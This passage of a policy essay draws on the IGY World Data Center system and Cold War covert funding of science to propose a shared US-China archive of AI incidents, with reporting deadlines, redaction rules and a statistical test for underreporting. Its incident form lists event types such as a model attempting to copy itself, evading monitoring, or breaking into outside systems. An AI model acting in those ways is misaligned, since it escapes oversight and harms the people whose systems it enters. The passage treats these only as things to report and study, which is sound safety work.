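*The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System* (Korsmo, 2010) found that the system's designers wanted full and open access for scientists but also respected each investigator's right to publish results. The Soviets did not resist this openness at first. Bulkeley credits Vladimir Belousov with persuading CSAGI's 1955 assembly to make the data available to all scientists, although the evidence is an unattributed intelligence report in an Australian archive.

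### What a country had to deposit

Because the data had military uses, the IGY's planners needed an argument for releasing them. They distinguished "basic data", meaning individual readings that have little value without their context, from "final products" such as reports, which a government could still classify. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes this distinction in its account of research by the historian Elena Aronova. CSAGI then published guides listing the data it wanted in each field.

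In oceanography, for example, the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Manual on international oceanographic data exchange* (1965) sets out the rules for data from 1960 onwards, with looser deadlines than the earlier guide. A country first declared a research programme, which implied that it would share the results. After a cruise, a ship's scientists had about three months to send a list of the places where they had taken measurements. Temperature and salinity readings were due within nine months, and chemical, biological and geological data within a year. Coastal stations had one or two months.

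Each record gave the date, time, position, depth and name of the ship or station, generally in metric units. The scientists had to correct the data for instrument errors before sending it, and describe their methods. They could use forms suited to machine processing, or punched cards if they explained the code. They were responsible for the data's accuracy, but staff at the centres could point out mistakes.

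The country then sent a copy to each centre, or to just one centre, which had two months to duplicate it for the others. Every six months the centres were to publish catalogues listing their holdings by field, country, station and period. The national organisation that had sent the data checked these catalogues for anything missing.

Scientists in any country could order copies, which the centre was supposed to supply within three months for no more than the cost of copying and postage. They could also visit and work with the material there. The host country paid for the centre without any money from ICSU. As far as possible, a centre also gave each contributor as much data as that contributor had supplied, from another field if necessary.

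Countries could still withhold some data. The exchange of ship observations covered only measurements made outside territorial waters. Countries could also keep "non-standard" data at home and release them on request. These included many measurements of currents, gravity, magnetism and underwater sound. The official reason was that such data came from experimental methods or needed elaborate processing, but several kinds would also have been useful for submarine operations. In return, countries were to send the centres an index entry giving the position, time and type of each measurement and where the data were held, so that foreign scientists would at least know what to request.

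The International Council for Science's *Principles and Responsibilities of ICSU World Data Centers*, a later version of the general rules, bars classified data from the centres and allows scientists up to two years of privileged use of data they collected.

The centres collected a great deal of material, most of which scientists at the time never used. Aronova, in *Doing Things with Data*, calls the centres "gigantic copy centers" and describes hundreds of miles of microfilm.

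### What came late or never came

At the end of 1957 the Soviet centre had not yet opened, and 18 Soviet Arctic stations were not recording 38 types of data. Deliveries were generally slow to start, and it took until the end of 1959 for them to show that the system worked. A coordinator in Brussels monitored what reached each centre.

According to Bulkeley, the American IGY committee commissioned its own survey of Soviet data in May 1959. The survey found the flow of data "considerable", and above the world average in several fields. The data on auroras and glaciers were weak, and the supply of rocket and satellite data was still unsatisfactory.

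The Soviets were disappointed too. Countries outside the Eastern bloc could choose whether to send data to Moscow as well as to the Western centres, and many chose not to. In many categories, fewer than half of the IGY's national committees had sent Moscow their data for 1957–59.

Foreigners could not easily notice every gap in the data. On 10 March 1958 eighteen men from powerful Soviet organisations met in Moscow to discuss ocean data. They saw the value of keeping all Soviet readings in one archive, but did not want to send abroad the "internal observations" that Soviet ships made under the Five-Year Plan. They decided to store everything at World Data Center B, keep the internal observations strictly apart from the IGY data, and release only the IGY data. This probably broke no rule, since each country decided what to assign to the IGY. An American who checked Soviet deliveries against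 the Soviet IGY programme would have found nothing missing.

The gap in satellite data was much easier to see. In June 1957 Belousov brought an outline of the Soviet rocket and satellite programme to a CSAGI meeting in Brussels. Richard Porter, who chaired the American satellite panel, listed on his copy twelve things that the Americans had disclosed and the Soviets had not, including launch sites, tracking systems and instruments. The Soviets also kept launch dates secret, according to James because they said they wanted to avoid "boasting". In 1960 World Data Center B, whose responsibilities included rockets and satellites, issued a tally of everything it had sent and received, and it listed nothing for either.

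Soviet secrecy caused only some of the trouble. In August 1957 the head of the Soviet IGY committee sent the Americans a letter giving the radio frequencies the first Sputnik would use. The letter reached Washington, but nobody passed it on to the satellite panel, and after the launch in October Western scientists had to hurriedly adapt their tracking equipment.

Countries that noticed a gap could not impose a penalty, but they could withhold favours or negotiate. The Americans refused to host a conference on rockets and satellites until the Soviets put something in writing, and agreed after Belousov delivered the outline. Archibald Day, the retired British admiral who coordinated the centres, went to Moscow in January 1958 to settle the rules on satellite data. The Soviets discussed the rules fairly positively, then sent their own version, which they said they would "stick to". Another attempt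 to agree on the rules failed in July, and the guide CSAGI published in 1959 reflected the disagreement.

One unresolved question was whether a country that recorded signals from another's satellite should send the raw recordings to the satellite's owner. The Soviets needed foreign recordings more than the Americans did, especially from the southern hemisphere. This gave the Americans some leverage but does not seem to have brought them fuller Soviet data.

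Both main centres also counted the pieces of data they received and sent. According to the Max Planck Institute's account, Soviet geophysicists repeatedly told their patrons that the Soviet Union was gaining more from the exchange than the other side. These claims probably helped protect the centre in Moscow. They also suggest that some imbalance is tolerable, provided each side can tell its own government that it is gaining.

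### From the IGY to the World Data System

In 1960 ICSU's geophysics committee recommended continuing the centres indefinitely. Participation remained voluntary. By 1964 many members of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission had still not declared a national programme, and the commission could only urge them to.

Routine duplication of data ended more because of cost than politics. The International Council for Science's *The Modern WDC System* explains that satellite archives became too large and expensive to copy. By 1987 more than half of the world's standard magnetic observatories were recording digitally, but most of the digital data never reached the data centres. World Data Center A's *A Directory of Geomagnetic Observatories with High-Resolution Digital Results, 1987* (1987) listed which observatories deposited their data, which would supply it through a centre on request,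 and which expected users to write to the observatory directly.

Some of China's IGY data reached Moscow even after China withdrew, and in 1988 China opened its own World Data Centers. In *The Electronic Geophysical Year (eGY) and the World Data Center System*, Clark, Minster and Kihn (2008) counted more than 51 centres in 12 countries. That year ICSU's members agreed to replace the centres with a World Data System, which also admits archives that were never World Data Centers. The system's members commit to open data, which NASA lists as one of the benefits of joining.

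The World Data System accredits archives but does not require them to copy each other's holdings. That is sensible for weather records, which no government is likely to delete in retaliation. An American–Chinese archive on AI has to survive disputes between the two governments, so the older design with full duplicates suits it better.

### An archive of AI incidents

If American and Chinese scientists agreed to archive reports of AI incidents, a university or non-profit institute in each country could hold a full copy, with a third in Singapore, where researchers from both countries have already met. An office in each country, acting like an IGY national committee, would collect reports from companies, check them and send identical copies to all three archives. Each host would pay for its own archive. Researchers from any country could copy the records free, since copying a digital file costs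 almost nothing.

| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Identity | Record number, country and company |
| Dates | When the incident began, when staff noticed it and when they stopped it |
| System | The model's name if the public can use it, otherwise "unreleased"; the tools and network access it had |
| Setting | Training, internal testing or customer use |
| Event | A choice from a fixed list, such as a break-in to an outside system, an attempt by a model to copy itself, evasion of monitoring, theft of model weights or help to an attacker |
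| Severity | 1 if it stayed inside the company; 2 if it reached an outside system without lasting damage; 3 if it caused lasting damage or exposed private data; 4 if it killed someone or stopped an essential service |
| Discovery | The company's own monitoring, a victim or an independent researcher |
| Cause and remedy | Which safeguard failed and what the company changed |
| Withheld | One line for each omission, giving its type, the reason, who holds it and when they will review it |

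On the 15th of each month, every company would file a record of each incident it discovered the previous month, or a form stating that it found none. The longest delay would be about six weeks, which is acceptable because urgent warnings would go through officials. As with the oceanographers' cruises, the first filing could be brief, and the company would have another 90 days to complete the entry on cause and remedy.

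The company would redact training methods, unfixed software flaws, the exact wording of instructions that led a model to do something dangerous, and unreleased models' scores on dangerous abilities. It would name victims only with their consent. It would list every omission in the last field, as in the oceanographers' index of data kept at home. After two years, the longest period of privileged use that ICSU allowed, the company would have to release the item or give a new reason for withholding it.

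The national office would first verify an entry by inspecting the company's logs without taking copies. Each year, a small panel from third countries, bound to secrecy, would inspect a random tenth of the records. Companies could make this easier by filing a cryptographic hash of their full internal report. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the company adds some random text to the report before hashing it, nobody can work out the contents from the code, but an inspector who reads the report a year later can still confirm that it hasn't changed since the filing date.

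The inspections would be the hardest part to negotiate. Chinese rules require a security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad, and American export controls may cover unpublished technical details. Both national offices would probably need their governments to approve the list of fields in advance.

### Detecting underreporting

The organisers of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) could tell which data were missing, because national programmes listed their stations and what each would measure. Nobody knows how many AI incidents to expect, so each country needs evidence from outside the other's companies to tell whether any went unreported. For example, when a model breaks into an outside system, the victim or a security firm may have a record of it.

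Suppose American companies file 30 records in a year of their models entering outside systems. Over the same period, Chinese victims and security firms independently identify 20 such incidents and trace them to American models. Chinese analysts find only 10 of these 20 in the archive. If the 20 are a fair sample, American companies report about half of their incidents, so about 60 occurred and 30 went unreported. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of a later catch have marks.

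With only 20 cases, the estimate is rough. The true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, which would put the total between 43 and 100. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on what result entitles one to question the other. They might accept, for example, that even an honest country misses one incident in ten, and require the reporting country to explain if 15 or fewer of the 20 known incidents appeared in the archive. Under that rule, a country that reported 90 per cent of its incidents would be questioned unjustifiably about 4 per cent of the time, while one that reported only 60 per cent would be questioned about 95 per cent of the time.

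These figures probably understate the gap, because a company is more likely to report an incident that a victim already knows about. The method also relies on tracing an intrusion to a particular company's model, which is often difficult, and it cannot detect incidents that never leave the company. If one country's companies report 40 internal incidents and the other's report none, the second group may be hiding theirs or may not be looking for them.

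Test results are easier to check because, with an agreed list of tests, the expected total is known, as it was in the IGY. If a country's companies release 12 frontier models in a year and each should undergo 10 tests, the archive should receive 120 results, and everyone can see if any are missing. Outsiders can also repeat the tests if they have access to the model. American laboratories can download open Chinese models, but Chinese researchers cannot download the leading American ones. They would have to trust testers in a third country, and might reasonably ask for something in return.

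### What existing AI databases do

The databases and testing networks of 2025 and 2026 have some of these features, but none connects the two countries. An American non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which had catalogued more than 1,000 incidents by the end of 2025. Companies have no deadline for reporting to it, and readers cannot tell what is missing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a similar collection. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. These criteria would be a good starting point for the archive's fields, although China is not an OECD member.

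Governments have begun to require incident reports from companies, but generally keep them confidential. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Signatories of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI have two to 15 days to report, depending on the harm. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. A company that has already written such a report could redact it and file it in a shared archive with little extra work.

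For test results, the nearest equivalent is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In 2025 several of them ran the same tests on AI agents, mainly to learn how differences in method affect the results. This is useful preparation for a shared archive, because two countries' scores are hard to compare if their testers use different methods. The network publishes a report on each exercise, but it has no duplicate archive to which every developer must contribute.

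### Why geophysicists had more reason to share

One aim of the IGY was "to secure data from all parts of the world", according to its programme report, quoted in the National Academies' *The International Geophysical Year*. No country could do that alone, and one that withheld data risked losing the foreign observations it needed to interpret its own.

An AI company can test its own models as often as it likes, and it learns little about them from a rival's test results. Filing a record may embarrass the company, expose it to lawsuits or help a competitor. Most companies would prefer to read everyone else's records and file none of their own, and scientists cannot change this by writing better rules.

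Incidents that cross a border are an exception. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese server, the company may know what instructions the agent had but not what damage it did, while the victim knows the damage but not the cause. Neither can fully explain the incident without the other's record, which is close to the geophysicists' position. It therefore makes sense to start the archive with these incidents, which are also the ones the test for underreporting can cover. Companies will probably file internal incidents and test results only if governments or large customers require it.

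## Keeping governments and funders from using the channel

Capture means that a government or funder uses a scientific channel for ends that participants have not agreed to or do not know about. An archive of AI incidents, or simply a list of the people in each country who test dangerous models, would be useful to an intelligence service. A government can also gain from a channel without capturing it. Washington and Moscow both expected prestige from the International Geophysical Year (IGY), for example, and the scientists who took part understood that.

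During the Cold War, governments and funders secretly financed scientific organisations, controlled who attended their meetings, and used them to gather intelligence, spread propaganda, and provide cover for other policies. The damage varied: the research was sometimes as good as any other, and some organisations carried on for decades after the public learned of these practices.

### Hidden money

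Between 1950 and 1967 the CIA paid for and supervised some supposedly private organisations that promoted American ideas abroad. Seeger (2019), a retired CIA officer, explains in a review of the historian Audra Wolfe's book *Freedom's Laboratory* that the money went through complicated secret networks and that the organisations' employees often did not know the government was involved. One of them, the Congress for Cultural Freedom, opened with a huge conference in Berlin in 1950. Another, the Asia Foundation, supported an American biology course for secondary schools in the early 1960s. According to Undark's *Science as a Cold War Propaganda Tool* (2019), scientists attended such organisations' conferences, wrote for their newsletters and helped to run them.

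In February 1967, the magazine *Ramparts* reported that the CIA had secretly financed the National Student Association, a federation of American student governments. Once officials admitted this, journalists could trace CIA money to other groups. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a panel and accepted its advice that federal agencies should stop secretly funding educational and voluntary organisations. Warner's *Hearts and Minds* (1998), the CIA's internal history of these relationships, became public only in May 2025.

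Some of the work was sound, including Minerva, a journal on science policy that the Congress for Cultural Freedom started in 1962 and in which scholars still publish. The Congress changed its name and lasted about another decade, mainly on money from the Ford Foundation, and the Asia Foundation survives with State Department support. The secrecy still did harm, since readers could not tell which views reached them only because the CIA paid. Poole (2020), reviewing the same book, notes that recipients such as the chemist Michael Polanyi and Eugene Rabinowitch, a leader of the atomic scientists' movement, kept insisting that they had always been independent. They may have believed it, since a funder seldom needs to give orders to people who already agree with it.

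Seeger defends the secrecy as the only credible choice against Soviet propaganda, and quotes Wolfe's concession that "science diplomacy worked", in the sense that many Soviet scientists eventually adopted Western ideas about scientific freedom. But openly provided money also paid for contact. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* records that the Ford Foundation gave almost $7 million between 1953 and 1974 to the two bodies that ran American academic exchanges with the Soviet bloc, more than they received from the State Department and the National Endowment for the Humanities.

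A donor can claim the channel as their own even when the funding is public. Everyone at Pugwash knew that Cyrus Eaton had paid for the first conference. In September 1960 Eaton told the press that the next session of "his" conference would be in Moscow because the State Department had refused to admit Chinese physicists. According to the historian Carola Sachse, the strongest reaction came from the three American members of the Pugwash committee, not from Washington. The Moscow meeting went ahead that winter, and Pugwash outlasted Eaton, its first patron.

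### The Berkner report

Lloyd Berkner was finishing a study for the State Department when he and Sydney Chapman took up the idea of a third polar year at a dinner at the Van Allens' house in April 1950. The public version of the study, *Science and Foreign Relations*, appeared in May. It proposed a science office in the department and science attachés in American embassies, who would help scientists travel and exchange information. A secret supplement, dated two weeks after the dinner, dealt with intelligence.

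*The Origins, Work, and Legacy of the World War I Science Attachés* (Lisle) quotes the minutes of a State Department meeting on 8 May 1950, now in the US National Archives, at which Berkner explained that the public part could stand alone but "should be considered as a cover for the classified section". In the supplement, he suggested that attachés could serve as specialist interrogators when needed. He wanted the intelligence agencies to stay out of sight, both because many American scientists disliked working with them and because a known connection would cut the attachés off from their best sources. *Scientific Internationalism, Scientific Intelligence, Or Both?* (Wolfe 2019) describes the plan as using "civilian, unwitting American scientists" to gather intelligence.

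A government blunder revealed part of this. In June 1955 a commission under former president Herbert Hoover recommended, in an unclassified public report, that the CIA take over the collection of scientific intelligence and appoint attachés for the purpose. In *The Science Attaché Program*, a 1966 article for the CIA's in-house journal, Lexow recalls the dismay at the agency and the State Department, and the subsequent trouble recruiting eminent scientists. Berkner's part stayed obscure for much longer. Korsmo writes that a biography published in 2000, based largely on newly declassified papers, led more than one veteran of the IGY to admit to having had no idea what Berkner had been doing.

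The plan failed as espionage. Lisle concludes that the attachés were not spies and that the CIA never told them what it hoped to get from them. Joseph Koepfli, the State Department's science adviser, had opposed intelligence briefings because, according to a CIA memorandum, he thought they would distort the attachés' work. Lisle's "never" may be slightly too strong, because in 1953 the department agreed to pick, where it could, attachés willing to cooperate "knowingly and fully" with intelligence, and Lexow remembers candidates who refused the job when they learned it involved intelligence work. Still, Lexow's main complaint is that the attachés spent their time helping scientists and sent back little that the CIA wanted.

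The plan hurt the attachés anyway. A French communist journal accused them of spying, and many foreign colleagues kept their distance. The chemist Richard Arnold, posted to Bonn in 1952, first had to convince two prominent German scientists that the suspicion was wrong. Within a week he had more invitations than he could accept in fourteen months. By 1956 every attaché post was empty, as much because of budget cuts and anti-communist attacks on the State Department as because of the rumours. The department appointed seven new attachés in 1958, after Sputnik, and had 23 in 17 embassies by January 1965.

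### Intelligence at international congresses

Another agreement affected the unions more directly. *The Collection of Scientific Intelligence from Overt Sources Abroad* (1953), a set of CIA papers that the agency released in 2019, includes officials' discussion of American scientists who attend international congresses in an unofficial capacity. The State Department was to send the CIA a list of names, and the agency would choose from it and "directly finance the travel as necessary". The department accepted this as a basis for cooperation in January 1953.

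The papers show what the two agencies agreed, but not how often they acted on it or whether the travellers knew who was paying. A scientist on such a trip probably gave the same lecture as on any other. But the other delegates would have believed they were talking to a private person, and may sometimes have been wrong.

W. Park Armstrong, the State Department's intelligence adviser, wrote to the CIA in June 1952 that journals, visits and conferences already supplied much of what intelligence needed from countries outside the Soviet bloc. He warned that obscure visitors who asked questions and offered nothing in return would cause resentment and might "dry up" the normal contacts. *Spying in Plain Sight* (2020), an essay Wolfe adapted from the book for Distillations, judges that the CIA's debriefing of scientists after their travels also failed to produce useful intelligence. The agencies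 seem to have risked the trust of foreign scientists for very little. Soviet intelligence had similar interests, as a spy case at an East–West research institute near Vienna later showed.

One of the CIA's early requests was only for biographical information about foreign scientists, which a 1948 directive put the agency in charge of collecting. An AI safety group that publishes full biographies of its members, with their employers and specialities, gives both countries' intelligence services some of the same information.

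### Control over who attends

The Soviet state decided which unions its scientists could join. *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy* (2024) reports that the government approved membership of the International Astronomical Union on 2 March 1935. The state also paid the chemists' union 675 gold dollars a year from 1933 to 1939 without taking part in its governing body. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, watched Stalin restrict scientists' foreign contacts, as The New Republic's *How the Cold War Defined Scientific Freedom* recounts.

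It can be hard to tell what a delegate under instructions thinks or understands. At the IGY's 1955 meeting in Brussels, N. Pinus joined the working group on rockets and satellites as an observer, made no comment, and seemed to speak no English. At a Soviet embassy reception, Peter Wyckoff, an American member of the group, thanked Pinus for the invitation. Pinus answered in perfect English, "I am glad you could come," and walked away. Korsmo's source is a report by Wyckoff, who attended as a scientist but worked for the US Air Force.

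The United States also selected who could take part, mostly by keeping people out. Distillations cites estimates that the McCarran Act blocked half of the foreign scientists who tried to visit. Koepfli's staff spent more than a hundred hours clearing a single visitor. American scientists could also come under suspicion for whom they met abroad. Jeffries Wyman, the science attaché in Paris, was responsible for welcoming visiting American scientists. In 1954 FBI agents summoned him to the embassy in Rome to explain a meeting with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a suspected Soviet informer.

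Foreign colleagues took all this for granted and made allowances, so nobody had to expose it. The Soviet Academy's chosen delegates still did useful work in the IGY and at Pugwash, but the arrangement harmed the people left at home. From the mid-1970s, dissidents such as the physicist Andrei Sakharov pressed Moscow to honour the human rights commitments it had made at Helsinki. According to Poole, they denounced foreign delegations whose excessive tact helped the authorities hide the truth. A convener who accepts whoever the other academy sends may keep a useful channel open while helping that academy silence its critics.

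### The World Federation of Scientific Workers

Scientists from 14 countries founded the World Federation of Scientific Workers in London in July 1946, on the initiative of a British scientists' union. Its president, the Nobel laureate Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a member of the French Communist Party, and the British Marxist J. D. Bernal was among its leaders. Chinese bodies aligned with the Communist Party belonged to it from early on, and Gordon Barrett's *A Scientific United Front at Home and Abroad* (2022) traces their involvement. The Federation was open about its politics. At its 1955 assembly in Berlin, Bernal thanked the East German hosts for their "generous hospitality", and the Federation printed the speech in its *WFSW Bulletin* (1955), which anyone could buy for sixpence.

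The Federation's worst episode began in 1952, when the Chinese and North Korean governments accused the United States of spreading disease in the Korean War. Joliot-Curie, who also led the Soviet-backed World Peace Council, publicly supported the charge. That autumn, an international commission organised through the Peace Council, whose best-known member was the British biochemist Joseph Needham, upheld the charge, relying on witnesses and specimens that the Chinese authorities supplied. Barrett's *A Disunited Front?* studies the diplomacy inside the Federation over the accusations.

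In 1998 scholars published documents, said to come from a Soviet archive, in which Moscow privately told Mao Zedong in 1953 that the accusations were fictitious. A few historians doubt that the documents are authentic. Whether or not the accusations were true, the commission's method was poor because it could not collect its own evidence or check what its hosts showed it.

The Federation still exists, with an office near Paris. Barrett observes that historians, when they mention it at all, treat it as a fringe body because of its open politics. Ienna views it more favourably, as a form of science diplomacy "from below" that, at least at first, gave members more say than the top-down scientific bodies did. Some of its leaders also did useful work elsewhere. Joliot-Curie, for example, signed the 1955 warning that led to Pugwash. Scientists with strong political loyalties can evidently contribute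 to a neutral channel, but the other side will not trust a channel they run.

### A satellite with two purposes

American scientists wanted to launch a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, and their national committee asked the government to support one. The government agreed, partly to prepare the way for spy satellites, a motive it kept from the scientists. In February 1955 a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack recommended, in a secret chapter on intelligence, that the United States develop a small satellite. Launching a harmless scientific satellite first would establish that countries may fly over each other in space, and spy satellites could then follow. The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* traces the idea to Richard Bissell, a CIA official who later ran the spy satellite programme.

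The resulting policy, NSC 5520 of May 1955, survives in a censored copy filed with the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957). It recommended launching the satellite under international auspices such as the IGY, "in order to emphasize its peaceful purposes", provided that this did not delay the American programme, reveal how the rocket worked, or imply that any country beneath the orbit had to consent in advance. On 29 July, the White House press secretary's *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955) presented the satellite as an American contribution to the IGY. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, even the leading civilian planners of the IGY did not know Eisenhower's real aim.

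In the mid-1980s, Walter McDougall and Stephen Ambrose guessed what the deleted passages of NSC 5520 contained. During the 1990s, researchers obtained a complete copy, which justified the satellite as serving "intelligence purposes", and then the panel's secret chapter. Historians still disagree about how much the right of overflight influenced Eisenhower's decision.

According to The Space Review, officials preferred a satellite with a clear scientific purpose to a quick stunt. When the Navy's Vanguard satellite went far over budget, Bissell had the CIA contribute several million dollars. The science was sound, and data from Explorer 1, the first American satellite, led James Van Allen to discover the radiation belts around the Earth. Before Explorer 1 launched, Sputnik had flown over most of the world without a formal protest, so the Soviets had already set the precedent that Eisenhower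 wanted.

The secret did not come out until a quarter of a century after the IGY, so nobody can say whether the programme would have survived disclosure. The Soviets might well have used it as a reason to withhold still more. The government found the method useful. It disguised the CORONA spy satellite as a scientific programme named Discoverer, and the satellite's first successful flight, in August 1960, brought back more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights, according to the National Security Archive.

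### State ties among the Chinese participants

In February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name means roughly "research network for AI development and safety". Fu Ying and Andrew Yao helped start it. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

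All of these bodies depend on the state in some way. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work, so a Chinese scientist could not lawfully refuse a request to report on a meeting. Because everyone involved can know this, the obligation alone does not mean that the state has captured the channel.

The association could cause problems if it became the only way to reach Chinese experts. Suppose a convener asked it to nominate China's experts on testing. It might leave out an engineer from a private company who had found an embarrassing flaw, and the convener would not know about the omission. The association is a loose network and has shown no public sign of wanting that role. Even so, conveners with direct contacts at several Chinese laboratories would be wise to keep them.

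### Money and state ties in the West

American and British participants have connections that deserve the same questions. In 2023 the British government appointed Yoshua Bengio to an advisory board for its AI taskforce, along with the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which provides the secretariat for Bengio's international safety report. Nothing suggests that Bengio has passed anything from the International Dialogues to GCHQ, but an official in Beijing could find his place on that board as suspicious as members of Congress find a Chinese professor's party contacts.

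The American government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. Part of the center's job is to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judging them less capable and less secure than American models and more inclined to repeat Communist Party positions. The center's staff would be obvious candidates for any working group on testing, but they would still have a duty to find out how good Chinese models are.

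Much of the private money for research on extreme AI risks comes from a few people who got rich in technology. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, finances many safety groups, and helped found a centre on existential risk at Cambridge. The Safe AI Forum's rule for the International Dialogues excludes money from corporate AI labs, but it would not by itself exclude money from a large shareholder in one. Even if such donors are sincere, Chinese participants might reasonably wonder whether a safety threshold that Anthropic already meets, and most Chinese developers don't, was influenced by the people who funded the research behind it.

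Money can also come from the Chinese side. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the Brookings Institution had accepted at least $300,000 from an American subsidiary of Huawei. Less than a year later, Brookings began its AI talks with Tsinghua. There is no evidence that the gift affected the talks, but a hostile reader in Washington could assume it did.

A government might back a joint testing exercise mainly to establish that its rival's models are open to foreign inspection, or to argue at home that binding rules are unnecessary because scientists are already managing the risks. The test results could be sound in either case.

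### Whether talks invite theft

Critics in Congress argue that China uses scientific contact to acquire American technology. In 2023 a group of House Republicans urged the State Department to let the two countries' 1979 science agreement lapse. The department renewed it in December 2024 but left out AI and other critical technologies. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have barred Americans from AI research with Chinese institutions. That September the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party counted about 1,400 recent papers with Defense Department funding and Chinese co-authors, more than half of them involving institutions linked to China's military research. These complaints mostly concern joint research, but a group that runs tests together is doing joint research even if it calls its work dialogue.

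American intelligence officers had the same argument in the early 1960s. One of them, Amos Wylie, complained in the CIA's journal that Soviet visitors came with a prepared plan for collecting secrets, while Americans in the Soviet Union were kept out of laboratories. McGrath, in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, conceded most of this. The committee that reviewed the exchanges had found that the Soviets might have a slight net gain in science, except in atomic energy, where the United States gained more.

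McGrath's best example concerns computers, a field in which the Soviets were behind. In 1962 the head of the Soviet Academy's computing centre pressed New York University to take two visitors for two months. A Soviet student then asked to attend a computer conference in Los Angeles, another scientist applied to study at Illinois, a delegation tried to add an IBM plant to its tour, and an economist with a record of involvement with Soviet intelligence proposed a long itinerary of computing sites. The State Department answered each request separately but treated them as one campaign. It held up or refused four and limited the economist's trip to a few universities that did no secret work.

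McGrath replied that Washington should judge the exchanges as a whole. In four years the Soviet Union had admitted more than 35,000 American tourists, while only 1,200 Soviet tourists had come the other way, giving Americans a view of a closed country that would have been unimaginable under Stalin. This was an intelligence officer's defence, and it counted as a benefit what Soviet officials feared. Two decades later, a subpanel with the highest security clearances examined how the Soviets were obtaining American military technology. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the subpanel's members called universities and open scientific communication "a very small part of this problem".

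That finding is less reassuring about a closed meeting with company engineers, who have unpublished knowledge. But there are easier ways to steal technology than through a safety dialogue, and two recent cases involved methods that didn't require a conference. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems, and in 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. McGrath's example supports screening requests for a pattern, especially in subjects where one side is behind, more than it supports avoiding the meetings.

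Both governments could also learn things that are hard to find out otherwise. American officials would like to know how Chinese developers test open models before release, and Chinese officials want to know whether American companies stop when a test goes badly. A scientist who reports home on these questions is gathering intelligence in a loose sense, but this deceives nobody if the other participants expect it.

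### Safeguards and where they fail

The convener should publish each donor's name, the amount of the gift and any conditions. It should also ask every foundation where its own money came from, because the CIA has used foundations to hide its funding. A foundation acting for a covert funder will lie, but its officers will have to do so in writing, which makes the scheme riskier and gives journalists something to check. The gift agreement should also bar donors from choosing guests, seeing drafts or speaking for the group, as Eaton did.

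A group can spread its costs so that no single funder can close the channel. Suppose 24 people meet twice a year at a total cost of $600,000. American and Chinese institutions might each pay $150,000 for their own members' travel and time, while at least three funders from other countries share the remaining $300,000, with a limit of $100,000 each. If any one contributor withdrew, the group would lose at most a quarter of its budget. However, the Chinese share would almost certainly come from a state body, and probably some of the American share as well. Balanced funding makes official influence visible and roughly equal, but does not remove it.

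The convener should invite people by name and keep its own reserve list, so that an institution that blocks one person cannot send another. CSAGI gave up this principle to bring in the Soviet Academy, and was probably right to. If a Chinese or American institution insists on nominating participants, the convener could allow it two or three of its country's twelve seats and mark them as nominated. If a government refuses someone a visa or exit permit, the convener should ask that person before publicising the refusal, because publicity may hurt them.

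Each participant should also declare who employs them, who paid for the trip and which officials they expect to report to. Someone with a secret obligation will not declare it, and the scientists in Berkner's plan would have had nothing to declare, because the plan was to keep them unaware. It is safest for everyone to assume that whatever they say will reach both governments. This assumption makes participants less frank, but also less likely to say something they would regret if it were later disclosed.

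One drafter from each country should work on each report in both languages, and the group should release the two versions together. Members need a right to publish a signed dissent. That right would have made it harder for the Korean War commission to base its verdict on one government's evidence, provided the commission had included someone from the accused side. These rules make reports slower to write and blander. Neither government should use the group's name in a campaign without its consent. Joseph Rotblat in effect enforced this rule when Moscow wanted Pugwash at its disarmament congress.

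If the group publishes its testing software and harmless test data, a laboratory in a third country can repeat the work and check the findings. This protects the science but doesn't reveal anyone's motives. In the same way, anyone could have checked the American satellite's orbit, which was public, without learning why Eisenhower wanted the satellite there.

Some capture will get past these safeguards, so the group should decide beforehand how to respond when it is discovered. It could commit to publishing what it knows within two weeks, returning or freezing the money, suspending anyone who knowingly concealed the capture, and asking a third country to recheck the affected results. A reserve covering six months of costs would give the group time to find another funder.

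## Turning scientific contact into agreements between states

Even when scientists guard their independence, their work changes what states do only if officials adopt an idea and sign an agreement. The best-documented Cold War case is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which wrote the working arrangements of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) into law and was signed by both superpowers. People who worked on Antarctic policy have disagreed ever since about how much the science contributed to the treaty.

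### Rival claims and Soviet bases

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men landing there, at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

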